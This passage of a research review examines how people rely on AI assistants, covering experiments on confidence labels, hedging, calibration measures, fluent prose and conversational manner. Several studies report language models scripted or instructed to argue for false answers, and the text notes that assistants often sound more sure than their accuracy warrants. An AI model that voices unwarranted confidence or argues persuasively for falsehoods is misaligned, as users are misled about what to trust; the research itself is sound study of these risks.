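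Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people more willing to say "I don't know", and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. Stakes had a similar effect, or similarly little effect, with and without AI. But in Studies 2 and 3, people with money at stake asked the assistant for fewer answers (4.53 instead of 5.27 out of six in Study 3). Stakes also made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments (correct answers rose from 7 to 14 percent in Study 4, for example). In Studies 3 and 4, stakes did not improve accuracy for people without AI. The extra motivation apparently helped people ignore the assistant rather than remember the film better.

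These results provide little evidence about whether people weigh arguments, because answers about film details contain almost no argument. If an assistant answers that a turtle is green, a user who doesn't remember the turtle can't find a flaw in the reasoning by thinking harder. She can only judge the source, by asking whether such a system is likely to know. In terms of the elaboration likelihood model, she lacks the ability to scrutinize the message, so she will rely on a cue however motivated she is.

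Whether deferring to an assistant is reasonable depends on what the user could have known, and these participants had some grounds for it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and assistants get most ordinary film questions right. Several leading models also often answered five of the six questions correctly when the researchers tried them. The participants' confidence of 75.9 is harder to excuse, because the questions were so obscure that people without AI were mostly unsure.

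### Learning from an assistant's record

Users who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge the adviser if they learn how often it has been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question asked whether a billiard ball or the Earth, shrunk to the same size, would be smoother. Participants then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with an "advisor" and answered those five again.

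In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer whether it was true or false. Participants read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and for the wrong answer in the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer.

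| Participants | Form of advice | Correct answers revealed after each question? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | Conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
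| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce the assistant's influence, since the difference between 38 and 48 percent is within the range of chance. The third experiment is the most worrying because the assistant talked people out of a correct answer in which they had an average confidence of 95 percent.

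When participants got feedback, the adviser's record strongly affected whether they followed its advice, but they did not always give the record enough weight. In the first experiment, 61 percent of participants still switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times out of four. Their own answers had been close to guesses, and the researchers estimate that people in this position would switch about 40 percent of the time by chance. But there were only two possible answers, so an adviser that was always wrong was as useful as one that was always right, because participants could pick the opposite answer. A participant who took the record at face value would almost never have switched.

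People may also notice errors without acting on them. Participants in the second experiment had no feedback but still rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer on one question, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

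The first experiment also tested whether distrust makes people think harder, as Priester and Petty's work on honesty would suggest. If it does, people should distinguish true claims from false ones better when the assistant has a bad record, but they did not. Measured by changes in confidence, arguing for the truth gave the always-wrong assistant less of an advantage than it gave the always-right one (p = .042). This result rests on only 76 final conversations, about questions people knew little about, so it is only slight evidence against the theory.

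### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human participants as advisers, giving both the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human advisers 65 percent of the time. They already agreed with the AI more often in the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record.

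A good record made the AI more persuasive but had no reliable effect for human advisers. After four right answers, 90 percent of participants switched to the AI's view, compared with 55 percent when it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent. The human advisers often knew little about the subject, and they made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they were defending the truth, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. A listener who learns that an adviser was right for a silly reason has good grounds to withhold credit, so this result may reflect some scrutiny of the advisers' reasons.

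Participants were not told whether their adviser was human, but 94 percent of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. The experiment therefore cannot separate trust in machines from the effect of longer and better arguments.

Agreement with either kind of adviser rose little over the session. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they came to agree with it in 83 percent of first conversations. After four right answers, this rose only to 90 percent, which is not a reliable increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that people lose it when they see errors. Feedback is therefore important, but many users will not get any. Someone who asks for career advice may wait years for the outcome and still not know whether the advice caused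 it.

### Do people weigh the reasons?

Several findings suggest that people pay some attention to what an assistant says. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, a hint was one line that named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. Hints changed 17 percent of final answers, while conversations changed 42 percent. This difference alone is weak evidence of scrutiny, because a long conversation could also impress people who were not following the argument.

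A better comparison is between true and false answers. In the first four conversations of that experiment, among people who received no feedback and initially disagreed with the assistant, 81 percent accepted its answer when it was true and 48 percent when it was false. With hints, the figures were 25 and 32 percent, so something in the conversations helped people tell true answers from false ones, and the true answers were not simply more plausible on their face.

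True claims had a larger advantage among people who had been more confident in their first answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the truth of the claim was independent of the assistant's record. They estimate that the advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 percent confident and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident. Nearly all of it came from people whose first answer was right and who were harder to talk out of it. This fits the idea that scrutiny requires ability, since someone who knows nothing about a subject has nothing to check an argument against. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge here, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

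Part of the truth's advantage came from conversations in which the assistant abandoned its position. It did so in 8 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend the truth. Without those conversations, the truth's overall advantage fell just short of significance (p = .053), though the link with confidence remained.

A true conclusion can also come with a poor argument, so these comparisons are only a rough substitute for the argument-quality test. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) came closer to that test in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave people advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others, such as whether to offer a partner the last slice of pizza. In their third study, a language model gave good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd reasons for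 its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Absurd reasons seem to have made the advice less persuasive, though Landes and colleagues put this cautiously.

They conclude that people accept advice that seems good enough, reading the reasons just closely enough to catch nonsense. In an earlier study in the same paper, the model first gave some participants inappropriate and rambling advice, but this did not make its later advice less persuasive. People seem to have judged each response separately, much as participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did when they got no feedback.

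The result of comparing good reasons with none has another possible explanation. Most adults can think of reasons to share a pizza, so those who received a recommendation without reasons may have thought of their own and weighed those. The absurd reasons could also have been a cue that the system was broken, leading readers to dismiss its advice without weighing anything further. A more informative test would compare strong reasons with weak but not absurd ones, on a subject where readers cannot easily think of their own.

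### Who checks more closely?

A high need for cognition gives some protection against an assistant's errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on it consulted the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, they were reliably better at rejecting its errors only in the pooled analysis of all three experiments, where an increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition roughly halved the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The same increase in fluid intelligence, measured with a two-minute reasoning test, cut those odds by nearly two thirds. The same increase in trust in AI more than quadrupled them.

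Jones and colleagues found a smaller effect in their first three experiments. The assistant persuaded people about 4 percentage points less often for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. After they corrected for testing ten traits, only the effect on confidence remained significant (p = .009), while the effect on whether people switched answers just missed significance (p = .054). A real but small link would be consistent with the replications of Cacioppo and Petty's work.

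Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability gave slightly more accurate answers at the start and were more confident in them, but they were no harder to persuade. Under the elaboration likelihood model, one would expect them to be harder to persuade, because knowledge makes people better able to examine an argument. However, participants rated their own knowledge, most were undergraduates, and only 3 percent of the ratings were "advanced", so we can infer little about how a physicist would respond to bad advice on physics. The finding does suggest that a course or two in a subject offers little protection when the assistant can argue fluently about the specific question.

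## Does a confident tone make people check less?

In most experiments that vary how confident an assistant seems, people follow its advice more often when it sounds sure. Few of these experiments measured whether people also checked the advice less.

An assistant can express confidence in several ways, which studies sometimes treat as the same. It may attach a score to an answer, such as "90 percent" or "high confidence". It may use words, from "undoubtedly" to "I'm not sure, but". Or it may write in an authoritative style throughout a conversation, as an expert would, without rating any particular answer. Users can compare a score with how often the answers turn out to be right, and they can do the same with wording, though less exactly, because people disagree about what "fairly sure" means. An authoritative style gives them no definite rating to compare with the results.

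### How to measure calibration

Calibration is how closely an assistant's expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions. It states 90 percent confidence on ten of them and gets seven right, then states 60 percent on the other ten and gets five right. It is overconfident by 20 points on the first ten and by 10 points on the rest. Researchers often average such gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers, to get the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated assistant. In this example it is (10/20 × 0.20) + (10/20 × 0.10) = 0.15.

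A calibrated assistant may still give users no idea which answers to check. If it is right half the time and always states 50 percent confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example with 12 right and 8 wrong answers, there are 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 35 pairs and ties in 46, so the AUC is (35 + 23) ÷ 96, or about 0.60.

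### When the score is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw a suggested answer, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident in it, and could change their own answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that ten were right. On eight puzzles the stated confidence was calibrated, meaning that it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven it was miscalibrated, meaning that it was high for a wrong answer or low for a right one. On the other five it was moderate.

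Advice with calibrated labels raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 18 to 23), while advice with miscalibrated labels raised it by only 2 points, barely distinguishable from zero.

The miscalibrated labels led to errors in both directions. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index for people whose first answer was wrong and who then received correct advice, with values above 1 meaning that they rejected the advice more often than they accepted it. The index was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones, so people mostly rejected correct advice when the system showed low confidence. A similar index for how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Since 0.46 is still below 1, people kept their right answer more often than not, even when the system showed high confidence in a wrong one. In this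 experiment, unwarranted doubt seems to have hurt people's decisions more than unwarranted confidence did.

People could produce all of these results without examining the advice. Someone who accepts every highly confident suggestion and ignores every doubtful one will do well when the labels are calibrated and badly when they are not. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatches, because they rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). But each puzzle always appeared with the same suggestion and label, so such a small difference could easily come from the puzzles. The puzzles may also explain why, oddly, people gave up right answers least often when the system was moderately confident (0.07), rather than when it was only slightly confident (0.14).

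The experiment shows that people rely on confidence labels. It did not measure reading time or checking, so it cannot show whether a confident label reduces scrutiny.

Fregosi and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2022 study in which Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou found that exaggerating an AI's confidence could sometimes improve users' decisions. The two results can be reconciled. If people undervalue good advice, as they did in Fregosi's study when the label was doubtful, some exaggeration may push them toward the right answer. But it would also make wrong answers harder to spot, so it should help only when the advice is much better than what users could manage alone.

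### What people make of a phrase

Most assistants express confidence in words, and people react strongly to small differences in wording. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with AI agents. Players saw a question and the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, for no points.

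*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports results for many phrases in a similar game. Players relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52 percent and on "I'm sure it's" 88 percent.

The later paper's main point is that the same phrase can have different effects. In one experiment with 50 players, two agents used identical phrases of moderate confidence, but one otherwise sounded very sure and the other doubtful. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five points more often when the doubtful agent used them. People apparently judge a phrase against the speaker's usual manner, so routine hedging may lose some of its effect.

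Reliance also varied by subject. Players relied on moderately confident replies 58.5 percent of the time in mathematics and 49.6 percent in law, perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation. Greetings had less effect than the paper's summary might suggest. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" made an agent seem much warmer but increased reliance by only 1.7 points on average. The paper also reports a 30 percent difference in reliance linked to how competent the agent seemed. That figure compares players who formed different impressions of the same agent, so it does not show that the impressions caused the reliance.

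These games measure how people interpret confidence when they have no other information. The answer was hidden, so players had no argument to scrutinize, and relying on the phrase was sensible. Choosing to look something up later also took no effort, because players never had to do it.

### Hedged, neutral and assertive answers

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested tone with complete answers. In this preregistered experiment, 304 people in the United States judged factual claims and controversial opinions. They marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. They could not choose 50, so they had to take a side.

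The researchers prepared six versions of each response. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or assertive ("undoubtedly"). The response was either brief, with one citation and one key fact, or detailed, with at least two citations, two facts and two statistics. A language model rewrote each neutral version in the other two tones, keeping the content the same.

| Tone | Average move toward the AI's position | Responses after which people moved away from it | How much people felt the AI had influenced them (0–100) |
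|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% | 56.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% | 63.1 |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 17.5% | 61.9 |

Both unhedged tones moved beliefs reliably further than the hedged one. Only the neutral tone made people more likely to change sides, multiplying the odds by about 2.1 compared with hedging. More detail had an effect of similar size, multiplying the odds of changing sides by about 2.4 and moving beliefs 3.7 points further. The effects of tone and detail on belief were largest among people who were initially unsure.

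Wu and colleagues conclude that overconfident language is less effective at changing people's minds. Their evidence is fairly weak, because they compared each unhedged tone with the hedged one but did not test the neutral and assertive tones against each other. Their results better support the conclusion that hedging makes an answer less persuasive, while adding "undoubtedly" to an unhedged answer gains little or nothing. The hedging result counts against Karmarkar and Tormala's idea that experts persuade better when they sound unsure, at least if participants saw the AI as an expert. The language model did not hedge unless the researchers told it to, so the tone it used by default was also the most persuasive.

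The experiment cannot show whether an unhedged tone makes people worse at catching errors, because the AI's factual claims were always correct. After each response, participants had to say which side the AI had taken, and they got this wrong about 10 percent of the time whatever the tone. This is only weak, indirect evidence that a confident tone did not make people skim, since the question was easy enough that a skimmer could usually answer it.

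The column of moves away from the AI's position suggests that people treated hedging as information. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim may reasonably drop to 80 percent after reading a hesitant answer that agrees with her. Wu and colleagues count that as a move away from the AI, even though she may not have thought about the reasons at all.

### Authoritative style and general warnings

Unlike a hedge, which applies to one answer, an authoritative style affects every answer an assistant gives. In 2024 Luise Metzger and colleagues used a mock-up conversational agent to compare the effects of this style and a disclaimer. The authoritative style increased people's trust in the agent, but telling them beforehand that it might give them false information made no detectable difference. People who trusted the agent more also had more favorable attitudes toward the subject of the conversation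 afterward.

A general disclaimer doesn't help users decide which answer to doubt, which may be why it had so little effect. Jones and colleagues also warned their participants that the adviser might be wrong, but many still abandoned correct answers because of its advice. The later experiments with complete answers found that hedges on particular answers do change what people believe. Metzger's study measured trust and attitudes, though, and people can trust an adviser more while reading its advice just as closely. The study supports the idea that style works as an authority cue, but it doesn't show that style reduces scrutiny.

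### What models know and what users think they know

An assistant can hedge in the right places only if its underlying model has some information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people reading them in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option, relative to the other options. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

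Across two main experiments, 301 people each read 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent right.

In the first experiment, people read the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how often the answers to the multiple-choice questions were right. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence separated them much better, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, and was also better calibrated than the readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the discrimination gap and the calibration gap, respectively.

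In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also varied the length. The shortest replies gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about 9 words. Short explanations typically had 24 to 34 words, and long ones 64 to 115.

People were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and there was moderate evidence of no difference.

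Steyvers and colleagues infer that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue. That is plausible, but the participants mostly lacked the knowledge to judge the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. Their low AUC could therefore reflect a lack of knowledge as much as a lack of effort.

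The effect of wording is also hard to isolate, because when the researchers told a model to express doubt, it often supplied reasons for the doubt. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the hesitant explanation from GPT-3.5 suggested that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. They would be, and the answer was right. A reader who became less confident may have been responding to this bad argument rather than to the words "not completely sure".

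Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence. They set two confidence cutoffs: answers below the lower one should begin "I am not sure", and those above the higher one "I am sure". From the second experiment, they kept only the judgments where the reader happened to have seen the wording that fit this rule. Among these, both gaps were considerably narrower than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation after the fact, and no participant used an assistant that consistently worded its answers this way.

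Even with matched wording, people did not answer more questions correctly. They were better able to recognize when an answer was doubtful, but they had no better answer to replace it with. Outside an experiment, the benefit would depend on what people do with their doubt. A patient who learns that an assistant is unsure about a drug interaction can call a pharmacist, but people in the experiment did not have that option.

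### Do assistants hedge in the right places?

Assistants have often not told users how uncertain their underlying models were. UC Irvine (2025) noted, when announcing the work by Steyvers and colleagues, that language models did not automatically say how confident they were. Wu and colleagues found the same in the unprompted answers in their experiment. Earlier research by Sabrina Mielke and others found that when models did express confidence or doubt, their wording was a poor guide to accuracy.

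Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this training may favor answers that are too convincing. Alternatively, once a model has stated an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

To check whether wording tracks accuracy, researchers can score ordinary prose for confidence and compare the scores with how often the answers are right. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), researchers built a scale for this by having a model phrase the same answer at five levels, from high confidence to a refusal to reply, and having people annotate the phrases.

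The findings above all concern models that existed by 2025, so they do not establish how well the wording of assistants in late 2026 tracks their accuracy. More capable models make fewer errors on most questions, but that alone does not improve calibration. If an assistant is right 95 percent of the time but always sounds equally sure, users cannot tell from its tone which 5 percent of its answers are wrong.

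### Do people examine a hedged answer or just discount it?

A person who reads "I'm not sure, but" may look more closely at the answer or may take it less seriously. Both reduce agreement. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to separating the two responses, because it recorded participants' actions as well as their answers.

In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most of them also saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight responses were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For a second group, half the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers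 placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8 percent of the questions right, compared with 63.9 percent of those who saw none. People who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9 percent right, but that improvement was not statistically significant. People without any AI did best, at 74.2 percent, but this is weak evidence about assistants in general because this one was wrong half the time.

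The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Kim and colleagues did not plan the analyses in the last two rows in advance, so those figures are only suggestive.

| | First person, no hedge | First person, hedged | Impersonal, no hedge | Impersonal, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 79.5% | 73.4% | 84.7% | 70.9%* |
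| Reported using their own web search | 23.0% | 34.1%* | 19.2% | 26.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.00 | 2.19 | 1.84 | 2.23* |
| Correct when the AI was right | 92.2% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The best evidence here that confident wording reduces checking comes from a study in which some answers were hedged, in the first person for one group and impersonally for another. When an answer came without a hedge, people in the first-person group searched the web for themselves less often, and people in the impersonal group spent about 23 seconds less on the question. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Of the 186 people who saw hedges, thirteen said uncertainty had prompted them to do their own search, and eleven said it had led them to the links in the response. The click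 data do not support the second claim, since people in the first-person group clicked on links no more often when an answer was hedged.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. If users merely discounted hedged answers, they would reject right and wrong ones alike. With first-person hedges, users' accuracy fell by 3 points when the AI was right and rose by 8 points when it was wrong, which looks as if they examined the answers. With impersonal hedges, accuracy fell by 12 points and rose by 15 in the same two cases, which looks more like discounting.

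But someone who ignored the AI and searched the web would also have gained more than she lost. On questions the AI answered correctly, people without AI were right 77.9 percent of the time, 11 points less than people who saw only unhedged answers. On questions the AI got wrong, they were right 64.7 percent of the time, 32 points more than that group. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether a person scrutinized the AI's message and found a flaw in its reasoning, or stopped reading and checked the answer with a search engine.

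Hedging may also shift people's attention between answers without increasing it overall. People in the two groups that saw hedges spent no more time per question (2.10 and 2.03 minutes) than people who saw none (2.13 minutes). They may have spent more time on the hedged answers and less on the unhedged ones. This would be useful if the hedges marked the answers more likely to be wrong, but dangerous otherwise. It did no visible harm in this experiment, since both groups that saw hedges caught errors in unhedged answers at least as often as the group that saw none.

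Later work suggests that random hedging is riskier than it seemed in 2024. First-person hedges on correct answers did Kim's participants little harm, but Fregosi's participants rejected most of the correct advice that came with low confidence. This is probably because Kim's participants could look up a medical question, while Fregosi's had little to rely on except the reasoning that had already led them to the wrong answer.

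## Do fluent prose and a conversational manner make people check less?

Even without a statement of confidence, an answer can seem authoritative because it reads smoothly or because the assistant chats like a well-informed friend. Text seems truer to people when it is easy to read. The effect of a friendly manner varies between experiments, and hardly any of this research measured how much people checked what they were told.

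### Why easy text seems true

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Clear type, familiar words and predictable sentences increase it. People notice the ease but rarely ask what caused it, and they often take it as a sign that a claim is familiar and probably true.

In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Statements that came up every time seemed truer as the sessions went on, whether or not they were true. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found a similar effect without repetition. They showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easier or harder to read against the background, and people judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made false statements more believable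 even to people who knew the right answer, such as people who knew that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is a kilt and not a sari.

Judging human authors by their fluency is fairly sensible, because someone who can explain a drug interaction in clear, orderly prose has usually learned something about it. But a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, attributes this partly to training that aims at plausible language rather than truth. The paper also lists the "truth effect", psychologists' name for results like Hasher's, among the human weaknesses that make such text convincing. If all of an assistant's answers are equally fluent, they all become more believable, including the wrong ones.

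In Chaiken's model, easy prose could make readers feel as confident as they want to be sooner, so they stop before examining the reasons. The truth experiments don't test this because they measured belief, not how closely people checked. Ease might make a claim seem slightly truer however long people think about it.

### Does difficult text make people think?

In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues proposed that difficult text might prompt readers to stop and think when easy text would not. In their best-known experiment, 40 Princeton students solved the three puzzles of the original Cognitive Reflection Test. Students who read the puzzles in a small, pale italic font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in ordinary type. Alter and colleagues concluded that the effort of reading made students doubt their first answer and reason more carefully. In another of their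 experiments, difficult text also made people rely less on peripheral cues when they read a persuasive message, an effect that a designer worried about authority cues would want.

The puzzle result did not replicate. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 people, and found that the font had no effect on how many puzzles people solved. They also found no effect under the particular conditions they checked, such as among people of higher cognitive ability or in a laboratory rather than online. Hard-to-read fonts did slow people down slightly, which is a good reason not to treat reading time as a measure of scrutiny.

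Meyer and colleagues tested the puzzles but not the persuasion experiment, so difficult text could still weaken cues in some other way. But the persuasion result depends on the same idea, that difficulty prompts careful reasoning, and that idea failed in its most thorough tests. Designers therefore have little reason to expect faint type or clumsy wording to make users examine an answer. The elaboration likelihood model gives a reason to expect the opposite, since people who struggle to understand a message are less able to weigh its arguments and so rely on cues. Difficult text would also burden people with poor eyesight or limited English. The link between ease and apparent truth does not depend on Alter's result, so harder prose could make correct answers less believable without making anyone think about them.

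### Fluent but wrong, curt but right

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The tie has several possible explanations, only one of which is that the eloquence stopped people from noticing the errors. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 10, show three patterns that would all produce a tie.

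| What happens | Fluent, right | Fluent, wrong | Curt, right | Curt, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency earns extra credit | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Fluency keeps people from noticing errors | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Neither fluency nor accuracy matters | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, the fluent system with wrong answers gets the same rating as the curt system with right ones. In the first row, errors lower both systems' ratings by two points, so people are equally sensitive to errors in either style, and the fluent system starts from a higher rating. Fluency reduces scrutiny only in the second row. In the third, people may have been unable to judge the answers at all.

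The tie is worrying in any of these cases, because a user choosing between the two systems would have no reason to prefer the accurate one. But besides being harder to read than a fluent answer, a curt answer is shorter and may seem rude, and Steyvers and colleagues found that greater length alone made people more confident in an answer.

### The machine heuristic

Users also bring the machine heuristic to a conversation. In its positive form, this is the belief that machines are objective and accurate. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim found in 2019 that people who held this belief strongly were more willing to give their credit card details to an automated travel agent than to a human one.

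Someone can think a calculator is both accurate and unfeeling, so the negative form is not simply the reverse. A friendly manner could therefore increase trust by making the assistant seem more accurate or by making it seem less like a machine.

### Chatting with Aida

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested these possibilities in a preregistered online experiment with 477 people, who were told they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose one of several sample prompts and received an answer containing false information (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

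Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study, reports that the assistant was named Aida and gave scripted answers. The more conversational version greeted participants, made small talk, referred back to earlier details in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The less conversational version did none of this. The false claims stayed on screen for about eight seconds.

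Liao and Sundar combined the two versions with four ways of handling verification, which made eight groups in all.

| Condition | What participants could do | Did they find the information less credible? |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | Only chat | (comparison group) |
| Cue | See a sign about checking, but not check | Hardly at all |
| Forced action | Continue only after clicking a button to check | Yes |
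| Voluntary action | Click the button or skip it | Only those who clicked |

McVerry's news account describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, while Век's describes it as a "check this information" button that did not work. Either way, the cue reminded participants that the information could be wrong but gave them no way to check it.

People who talked to the more conversational version of Aida trusted it more, even when its claims were false. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic: the conversational version seemed less cold and mechanical, and people who saw it that way trusted it more. It did not seem more accurate or objective, so an assistant can apparently gain trust without giving people a new reason to believe its facts are right.

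The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence that manner affected trust. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned people to the two versions, but measured their beliefs about Aida afterward, along with trust. Someone who trusted Aida for another reason might therefore have described it as less robotic. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar gave a different explanation, the "social presence heuristic", roughly the sense of dealing with someone rather than something. The two explanations overlap, since an assistant that feels like a person probably feels less like a machine, and the data may not separate them.

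Greater trust also doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny. The voluntary condition measures checking more directly, because researchers can compare how many people clicked the button in each version. However, it had only 122 participants. If about half of them saw each version, the click rates would have had to differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

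### What the verification button did

Half of the participants in the voluntary condition (61 of 122) clicked the button. Those who did found the information less credible than people who had no button. But people who were already suspicious of Aida were probably more likely to click, so they might have given lower ratings even without checking.

Suppose half of the participants are skeptics who would rate the information 4.5 out of 7 without any button, and the other half would rate it 5.5, for an average of 5. Everyone then gets a button, but only the skeptics use it, and checking lowers their rating to 3.5. The people who checked now rate the information two points lower than those who did not, but checking caused only one of those points. The average across the whole group falls from 5 to 4.5, so offering the button lowers the average rating by only a quarter of the gap between people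 who checked and people who did not.

The forced condition avoids this problem because chance determined who had to check, so it is the better evidence that checking lowers credibility. The voluntary condition is more useful for predicting what would happen in a real product, where most people could ignore the button. The right comparison for that prediction is between everyone who had the option to check and everyone who lacked it.

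Checking and the conversational manner seem to have affected different beliefs. According to the conference abstract, checking weakened the positive machine heuristic, whereas the conversational manner had weakened the negative one. If so, checking does not undo the effect of the conversational manner. A user who has checked may still find Aida pleasantly human, but no longer assumes that its facts are right.

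The button let people check an answer without thinking about the reasons for it, as web searches did in the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues. Because the information they checked was always false, the experiment cannot show whether the button made people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious.

### A plain assistant that persuaded more

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that friendliness could make an assistant less persuasive. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4,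 which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

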